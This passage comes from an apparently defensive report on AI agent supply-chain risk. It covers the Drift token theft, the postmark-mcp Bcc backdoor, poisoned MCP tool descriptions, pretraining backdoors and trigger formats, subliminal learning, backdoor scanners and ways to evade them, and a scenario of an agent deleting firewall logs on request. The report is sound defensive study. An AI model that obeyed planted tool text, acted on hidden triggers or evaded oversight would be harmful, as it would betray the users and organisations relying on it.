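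Without such facts, the second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names they shared by the number that either of them produced. The average overlap was 22%. The highest, 34%, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, while the two Anthropic models overlapped by only 18%. A reviewer from another supplier is therefore not necessarily more independent. Reviewing is also a different task from writing code, and a model can readily accept an invented name it is given, as the one that credited a fictitious package to Microsoft did.

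The reviewer also needs the power to stop a command, because a warning alone may have no effect, as in the Crew AI runs that Triedman and colleagues describe. Ordinary software should hold each command until the reviewer approves it, and block it if no answer comes. Text planted in a package's files could still persuade the reviewer to approve, so a reviewing agent is better suited to rejecting commands than to authorising dangerous ones. It could reject an unknown package on its own, but deleting a production volume should also need approval from a person who can see what the volume contains.

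## Salesloft Drift and postmark-mcp: trusted suppliers that turned harmful

A reviewer that checks each command has little reason to block an approved tool that does something harmful alongside its usual job. Two incidents in 2025 began with suppliers that companies had already approved, and neither involved fooling a language model. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, the sales software firm Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift reach customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Attackers stole those tokens and copied the records. A month later, postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email, began secretly copying messages to an outside address.

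| | Salesloft Drift | postmark-mcp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning | 22 March 2025: the intrusion at Salesloft starts | 15 September 2025: the first version appears on npm |
| First known theft from users | 8 August | 17 September at the earliest, with version 1.0.16 |
| Cut-off | 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens | By 25 September: the package is gone from npm, but installed copies still work |

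### The tokens in Drift's keeping

An administrator logged in once to authorise Drift's connection to Salesforce. Drift then held two kinds of OAuth token. An access token gives access to the service, usually for a limited time, and a refresh token obtains new access tokens without another login. Drift could therefore reach the data without anyone from the customer present.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and used Salesloft's own GitHub tokens to look for further secrets. Later they entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the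 attackers got into the GitHub account, and the summary Salesloft published after the investigation does not explain this either.

The attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of their queries. The attackers first counted a company's records, then fetched details of its users and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Support cases are a promising place to find credentials, presumably because people paste them in when they ask for help. One stolen token could thus give the attackers access to systems that Drift had never been connected to. The attackers deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs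 survived.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, a later report by The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims probably lies between the two figures, since some companies will have found no impact and others will have found one but not disclosed it.

Salesloft's early advice was too reassuring. It said that the theft did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that on 9 August the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues then told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The experience of Elastic, a software company, shows why the wider warning mattered. Elastic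 had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated because it used Drift. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but it found one email account exposed through Drift Email.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, a fixed secret, had to cancel that key themselves at the other service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. In the meantime, Salesforce restored its link to Salesloft's main product but kept Drift disconnected until further notice, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

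### A long version history in two days

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. The npm package postmark-mcp carried its name, but Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. Koi, the security company that reported the backdoor, says the publisher copied the code from Postmark's official repository and later added one line. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also records the malicious behaviour as starting in version 1.0.16.

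Koi describes postmark-mcp as a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine, and warns of tools that work safely for months before becoming harmful. But postmark-mcp did not have months of safe use behind it. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the clean versions cover two days at most. A developer would have had to check the release dates, not just the version number, to see that the product was not mature.

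The added line put an outside mailbox's address in the Bcc field, which sends a copy that the other recipients can't see. To send a message, an agent gave the tool a recipient, a subject and a text. The tool added the hidden recipient, sent the email and reported success, naming only the recipient the agent had chosen, so even a very careful model would have had no sign of the copy. In the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published in full, the line is in the tool for ordinary messages but not in a second tool that sends messages from templates, so Koi's statement that the server copied every email is slightly too broad.

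The developer did not answer Koi's request for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm. This did not protect anyone who had already installed it.

### Downloads and users

The number of emails the package's author received is unknown. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day from 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in active use. Koi calls the estimate a guess, but also states as fact in its report that thousands of emails were stolen. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life.

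Many of those downloads were probably automatic. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that each new version of an npm package attracts about 100 to 150 downloads from mirrors, scanners and analysis bots. If the publisher released every version from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, that makes 19 versions, and even the low figure gives

19 × 100 = 1,900 downloads

which is more than the package ever had. Tenable ran its tests later and on other packages, so this does not prove that nobody used postmark-mcp. It does mean that the download count is almost no evidence that anybody did. Neither Koi, Snyk nor Postmark named an affected company. The Drift thefts are much better documented in this respect, with 22 companies on record.

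Attackers can also inflate download counts. Tenable found a package called ambar-src whose publishers uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours. When they added malicious code three days later, the package already had more than 30,000 downloads and a long version history that looked respectable. This trick will probably work on agents that choose tools by popularity, as well as on people.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

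Drift's customers had granted it standing access, a permission that stays valid whether or not anyone is using it. A chat agent needs to look up a customer record only while a visitor is chatting, but Drift's tokens worked at all hours and for every record within the permission. Because another company held the tokens, the safety of a customer's Salesforce data depended on Salesloft's GitHub account, which the customer could neither inspect nor protect. The tenets by Rose and colleagues call for access to one resource for one session, which is much narrower than the access Drift had.

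Someone who examined postmark-mcp on 16 September would have found harmless code and could reasonably have approved it. If the computer then installed updates automatically, that approval also covered a new version that nobody had examined. People usually approve a tool by its name, and the name had not changed.

The currency converter in the purchasing system could fail in both ways. A thief might steal a token for the company's order database from the converter's supplier, or that supplier might release an update that also reads the bank details of all the company's suppliers. Checking the converter carefully when buying it would not prevent either failure.

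### Poisoned descriptions and silent changes

MCP tools have another weakness that ordinary software lacks. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools with each one's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use, so text written by a supplier reaches the model before the agent calls any tool.

A poisoned tool description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, give the example of a company-data tool whose altered description leads the agent to read confidential files. In a variant they call a puppet attack, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another, honest one, for instance by making it fetch a different web address. The currency converter's description might say that every payment needs a "reference check"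 and ask the agent to include the supplier's account number. The payment agent could obey without any fault in the bank's tool. (The term is unsettled: Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, use "tool poisoning" for a tool that poses as another supplier's.)

In a silent change after approval, also called a rug pull, a tool behaves well until the user approves it, then changes its description or code. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that changes its description after the third call to instruct the agent to collect secret keys. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a desktop wallpaper program that starts uploading financial documents with its version number still at 1.0.

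By these definitions, postmark-mcp combined impersonation with a silent code change and had no poisoned description. Snyk recommends its own scanner for MCP servers, which checks for manipulated descriptions among other things, but acknowledges that this attack relied on a backdoor in the code rather than on prompts.

### Later attacks on MCP packages

Criminals can also take over a real supplier's package. In November 2025, a worm spreading through npm compromised the MCP server package of Postman, which makes developer tools. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) describes a payload that steals tokens. A customer who verified that the package came from Postman would still have received the malware. Attackers could then use the stolen tokens to access other services, as happened with Drift's.

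In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package called mcp-server-postgres that posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. Its name resembled the official package's name but lacked the prefix reserved for that package's owner. As soon as someone installed it, the package ran a script that sent information such as the computer's name to an outside server. This attack happens before the agent has seen a tool description or asked anyone for approval, so controls that begin when the agent connects to a server are too late to stop it.

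### What each control would have stopped

| Control | Drift | postmark-mcp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed and versioned tool definitions | No effect | Would have exposed the impostor if the agent's software insisted on Postmark's signature, but not the added line |
| Pinned versions | No effect | Would have protected users who had fixed a clean version |
| A confined MCP server | No effect | Probably no effect, because the copies went out through Postmark |
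| Limits on outgoing traffic | No effect, though limits on incoming connections at Salesforce would have helped | No effect unless the control also inspected the recipients |
| Short-lived, sender-constrained tokens | Would have stopped the theft if the attackers could not also get the keys | No effect |
| An inventory of suppliers | A faster response | A faster response |

#### Signed definitions

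Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP, against impersonation and silent changes. The supplier signs each tool's definition, which covers the name, description, inputs, version and the permissions the tool needs. The agent's software then does four things:

1. It checks the signature against the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if they don't match.
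2. It compares the version with the one the user approved before.
3. If the version is the same, it also compares a hash of the definition, so that a supplier can't alter the text under an old number.
4. If the version is new or the text has changed, it asks the user again and stores the new hash.

This would work well against the weather tool, whose description changes. Against postmark-mcp, only the first step would have helped, and only if the company had configured its software to reject every key except Postmark's. Otherwise, the publisher could have signed the package with his own key. The line he added was inside the server's code, and Snyk's comparison of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 found no other notable change, so the definition that agents received apparently stayed the same. In Snyk's copy, the server still reported its version as 1.0.0.

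ETDI can also include a hash of the API contract, the formal list of requests that a service accepts. Adding a hidden recipient doesn't change that list, nor does having the wallpaper program search the user's documents, as long as it still accepts the same requests. Bhatt and colleagues correctly trace the problem to code that can change on the supplier's side, but a signature on the definition doesn't cover that code. ETDI therefore relies on the supplier to sign a new version after such a change, which a dishonest supplier wouldn't do.

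Zhou and Zhang note that such records only help in deciding what to allow, and that the services still have to enforce the limits. Frequent updates would also cause approval fatigue.

#### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning a version means telling the package manager to install exactly that release. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor, but one that first installed the package on 18 September and pinned the newest release would have kept installing the backdoor.

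Tenable therefore also recommends waiting three or four days before accepting any new release, because researchers usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. That wait would have been too short for postmark-mcp. Its last malicious version appeared on 17 September and the package stayed available for some days, perhaps until the 25th, so a company with a four-day rule could have installed it from the 21st. A two-week rule would have been long enough, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless someone can make exceptions.

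A company can pin a version only if it controls a copy of the code. Many suppliers run their MCP servers on their own machines, so they can change the code at any time and customers cannot pin it. Customers could not pin Drift either, because Salesloft hosted it.

#### Confinement

Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the same computer as the agent, with all the rights of the user who started them. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to take most of those rights away. Each server gets a manifest, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything not on the list, so the server needs no changes.

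Their example of an attack it can stop involves a map server with Google's address in plain text in its code. A few lines later, the code builds a different address from a series of numbers and sends the request there. A reader could easily miss this, but a manifest that allows only Google's address would block the connection however the code hides the other address.

The team collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated manifests automatically from their source code. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied confirmed 80.9% as correct without changes. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds of delay on average. These results make it practical, but a manifest generated from malicious code might list the attacker's address as one the server needs. Someone should read each manifest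 before accepting it and compare it with the previous version after each update.

Bühler and colleagues state that access control can't prevent misuse of what the manifest allows. The postmark-mcp backdoor is this kind of misuse, because an email server has to contact Postmark and the backdoor sent its copies in the same request as the real message. The server's code could also fetch attachments from any web address, so a manifest that kept this feature would have had to allow very broad network access.

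Agents can also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. A malicious skill can act like a poisoned description, a malicious package, or both. Zhou and Zhang describe two defences. SkillGuard checks a skill's actions against a manifest and the session's permissions. SkillScope replays tasks to find actions in a skill that the task doesn't need, then changes the skill to restrict them. SkillGuard is closer to AgentBound and should have the same blind spot.

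#### Outgoing and incoming traffic

Snyk advises affected companies to block the author's domain at the edge of their network. This is sensible in case the malware does something else, but it would not have stopped the copies, because they went from Postmark's servers to the author's mailbox without crossing the company's network. To stop them, a company could have put a small gateway in front of its email service to inspect each request to Postmark and refuse any recipient the agent hadn't named. The fake Postgres server would have been much easier to stop, since it contacted an outside address directly.

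In the Drift thefts, the data went straight from Salesforce to the attackers without passing through the victims' firewalls. Limits on incoming connections at Salesforce would have been more useful. Genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of network addresses, and Salesloft tells its partners to treat a successful login from any other address as suspect. The attackers used the Tor anonymity network and rented cloud servers, whose addresses are not on that list. If customers had restricted Drift's tokens to the listed addresses, Salesforce would have blocked those connections. But the attackers had been inside Drift's AWS systems and might have been able to send their queries from there.

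This use of network addresses is consistent with zero trust because a listed address doesn't grant access by itself. A request must come from a listed address and also carry a valid token.

#### Tokens

Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection, because a thief who also holds a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. The attackers were active for 11 days, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token. A short lifetime helps only if the refresh token also expires soon or needs fresh approval, which is inconvenient for a chat agent that works around the clock.

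Sender-constrained tokens address the theft more directly, since a copied token is useless without the private key of the program it was issued to. But if Drift had kept those keys in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the attackers might have taken both. Hardware that uses a key without releasing it would have forced them to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

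Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even if the token protection failed. A chat agent that books meetings may need contact details, but probably not 10,000 support cases. If it does need cases, Salesforce or a gateway could cap the number it can read per hour at what a few hundred conversations would use. A delegation broker like the one Dantuluri and Sundi propose could issue a token for just one customer record when a conversation starts. Salesloft would have to redesign Drift to work this way, and a single customer has little power to demand that.

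#### An inventory

A list of suppliers helps a company respond quickly to an attack, though it cannot stop one by itself. Elastic knew where it used Drift, so it could start its investigation without waiting for a notice. Koi claims that MCP servers are missing from companies' asset inventories and don't go through the usual supplier checks. Koi sells a product for this problem, but the claim is plausible because a developer can install a server in a minute without telling anyone.

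The list should show what data each supplier can reach, which tokens and keys it holds, who can revoke them, and which version is in use. The revocation entry would have saved time in September 2025 for Drift customers with API keys, who had to find each key themselves. A regular review can also reveal unused connections, which the company can cancel before a thief finds them.

The list also has to cover the suppliers' suppliers, which keep changing. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft announced three new outside firms that process data for its services, including Drift. Customers would have learned about two of them, Ada and 1Mind, only from notices on Salesloft's website or in its mailings.

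## Poisoned models: what a buyer can and cannot verify

The language model inside an agent is also a supplier's product, and even an honest supplier may not know everything that went into it. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor with a harmless effect into every size of model they tested. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need far more documents.

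### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest received about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

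A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which Anthropic gives as the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish after it.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

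where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

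Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. An earlier study assumed that attackers control 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

"Near-constant" fits the number of documents needed to plant the backdoor better than it fits the backdoor's strength. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 documents, most of the difference between models disappeared.

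The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller training stage that adapts a model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

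In the pretraining experiment, the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rightly warns that the pretraining result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

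An attacker also has to get the documents into a developer's training set, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them. But it may not be very hard. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a well-known image collection would cost about $60.

### From gibberish to commands

Researchers have since tested larger models and more dangerous behaviour, though not both at once. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors planted during pretraining in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but the backdoors only made the models switch to another language.

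In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script when a trigger appears. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a computer's terminal. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, and the victim's own computer would supply that path.

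| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a planted rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Even that per-attempt rate is alarming for an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

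Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they matched clean models on tests of general ability. The poisoned documents were mostly unremarkable prose, so a filter on the training data would also have had little to detect.

However, the high success rates took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not repeat the reduction with the ordinary file path, which is the more dangerous trigger, so nobody knows whether a few thousand documents would be enough for it. The experiment suggests that backdooring an agent is feasible but takes far more than 250 documents.

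Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" with hidden behaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a round of preference training on clean data, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched off a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, yet their backdoor barely weakened. A plausible reason is that safety preferences train directly against harmful answers but have little to do with terminal commands.

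Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) therefore slightly overstates its case when it calls further clean training insufficient, but a buyer still can't rely on such training to remove a backdoor.

### Subliminal learning

Poisoned data can also look completely harmless. Developers often build a cheaper model, the student, by training it on the output of another model, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from the teacher through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

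1. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued thousands of number sequences, and a filter removed anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these answers. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

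The shared base model matters, since the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights in the original experiments. This suggests that the student picks up statistical patterns tied to those weights rather than a coded message that any model could decode.

The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. When the test used politicians instead of animals, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned Donald Trump rose from about 0.06% to 78%. But the method sometimes backfired, and Qwen became less likely to name dogs, tigers or elephants after training on the numbers linked to those animals. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at separating numbers linked to a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

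Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that the trait passed on best with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none, compared with a normal rate of 8.9%.

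Calling this an "artifact" understates its relevance to companies, because LoRA is a very common way to adapt a model. A shared base model may not be strictly necessary either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified attack that works across different models and survives 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. A buyer should therefore ask which models generated a product's training data, as well as which model the product started from.

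### Three risks in a downloaded model

A company that downloads a model faces three separate risks, and a control for one does little about the others.

| Risk | Main control | What the control misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file runs malicious code when someone loads it | A format that can hold only data, and a malware scan | Behaviour in the weights, and any separate program that comes with the model |
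| Someone swaps the weights between the developer and the buyer | A signature from the developer | Anything that went wrong before the developer signed |
| Training has put a backdoor into the weights | A record of the model's origins, and a backdoor scan | Sources the record leaves out, and triggers the scan doesn't find |

The first risk is ordinary malware. Microsoft (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a model file so that loading the model runs it. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* warns that this could silently give the attacker access to the buyer's computer. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can call other programs. Safer formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. However, some models also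 come with their own Python code, which can be just as dangerous if the buyer agrees to run it.

A signature lets a buyer detect swapped weights. The developer signs a list of hashes, one for each file, and the buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Changing even one of the model's billions of numbers changes the hash. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware also changes the hash, so a buyer who downloads a compressed copy from a volunteer needs the volunteer's signature too, and a reason to trust the volunteer.

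The signature proves where the model came from but doesn't show how it will behave. If the developer in Hu and colleagues' scenario had signed the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model, the signature would have been valid, because the model was poisoned before the signing and the developer didn't know. Signed tool definitions have the same gap. They would not have exposed the line that postmark-mcp's publisher added to its code.

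A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. For a model, it should include the base model, the training data, any models that generated that data, and the software used. If researchers later discover that a dataset was poisoned, the company can quickly identify which of its agents are affected. It can also see whether two products with different names are built on the same base model. But the supplier writes the list, and a single entry for a web collection, which may cover billions of pages, would not reveal 250 poisoned ones.

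A company that rents a model through an API can't hash or scan the weights, because they stay with the supplier. The supplier might also change the model without changing its name. The company has to rely on the supplier's own checks and on limits on what the agent can do.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

A team at Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

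1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces parts of its training data, including the trigger.
2. It finds strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
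4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings on more questions, and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The detection method found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

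Suppose a company believes that 1% of the models it might download have a backdoor like the ones in the first test. If the scanner finds 88% of them and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result is poisoned is

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

That is a useful reduction, but it applies only to backdoors similar to those tested. The 41 test models differed in size and training method, but the team trained nearly all of them with the same trigger and the same hateful sentence. The backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted in pretraining, as in the 250-document experiment, where the poisoned text doesn't follow a user marker.

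A trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears.

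Two other methods examine the model's internals. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analyzes the weights without running the model. This recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but for none of the 16 where the attacker had trained the model to evade the method. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used patterns of internal activity to separate prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger, which a buyer would not.

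Khilar's result is more worrying for a buyer. Attackers can download published scanners and keep adjusting a model until it passes, so a detection rate measured against attackers who didn't do this is probably too optimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers. Scanning takes few enough resources to be worth doing on every downloaded model, but a clean result isn't a reason to give the model extra permissions.

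### When the checker shares the backdoor

Suppose the manufacturer from the purchasing example downloads one model for all its agents. The file format is safe, the signature is genuine and the scan is clean. The company also adds a checker, a fifth agent that reviews every proposed payment. The checker has different instructions but runs on the same model.

The model has a backdoor. If a document contains a certain ordinary phrase about payment terms, the model treats the bank details in that document as verified. This is hypothetical, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour more complex than a fixed string as durably. A fraudster who knows the phrase could then proceed like this:

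1. The fraudster sends an invoice with the phrase and a new bank account.
2. The intake agent reads it and reports that the account is verified.
3. The analyst sees that the amount matches the contract and recommends payment.
4. The checker reads the original invoice, so that it doesn't have to rely on the other agents' summaries. This is normally good practice, but here it exposes the checker to the trigger as well.
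5. The checker approves the payment.

Two agents have made the same mistake separately because they share a flaw, not because one passed an instruction to the other, as happens in a prompt infection.

The company's tests would give it false confidence. Suppose that on ordinary faulty invoices, the purchasing agents miss 5% of the problems and the checker misses 5% of what reaches it. If these errors are independent, the share that gets through is

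0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

or one in 400. When the phrase is present, suppose each stage fails 90% of the time. Then

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the fraudulent invoices get through. A second checker on the same model would only reduce this to 73%. The company would still measure one in 400, because none of its test invoices contains the phrase.

A checker built on an unrelated model would miss the fraud about as often as it misses other problems, so 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, would get through. That is a large improvement, but it is hard to be sure that two models are unrelated. Two suppliers may have adapted the same base model, or trained their own models on the same poisoned web pages. Churilov's figures on invented package names also show that models from different companies can share mistakes that nobody planted.

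The company could instead give the checker only a form with the supplier, amount and account number. The phrase would then be less likely to reach the checker, but so would other signs of fraud in the invoice.

Ordinary software is a better check on the account number, because it has no language model that a phrase could trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege, lists of permitted actions and human confirmation for risky ones, which work whatever the trigger is. Here, a bank tool that accepts only accounts on file would block the payment. If the finance manager has to approve a new account, she should telephone the supplier herself, because the same model may have written a note in the file saying "the supplier has confirmed by phone".

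## The Five Eyes guidance of 2026 and what companies do in practice

Limits outside the model and a person's approval for risky actions are also central to the advice that governments issued in 2026. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes.

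The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Read strictly, this advice rules out the payment agent in the purchasing system. Much of the document nevertheless explains how to control agents that do high-stakes work. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they recommend, and they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

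### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. They report no incidents or measurements of their own, so the document is based on expert judgement.

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker misuses a purchasing agent's broad access |
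| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads a request or follows a hostile one | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
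| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning until the system is overloaded, accept one another's invented results, and then pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused an error | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each has only a fragment of the log |

These groups overlap. The update agent, for example, also has a privilege problem, because it could write to the whole file system when its job was to install patches.

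### The purchasing agent

The purchasing scenario develops in five steps:

1. An organisation lets one agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start.
2. Other agents come to rely on what the purchasing agent tells them.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
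4. With carefully written requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments.
5. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The agencies call this a confused deputy, the problem Hardy described in a compiler. They recommend separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which is roughly how the four-agent purchasing system divides its work. Checking permissions on every request would also stop the agent from changing contracts without authorization.

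But approving payments is part of its job, so a false payment could still pass that check. The agencies' remaining defence is to have a person approve high-impact actions.

### What the agencies recommend

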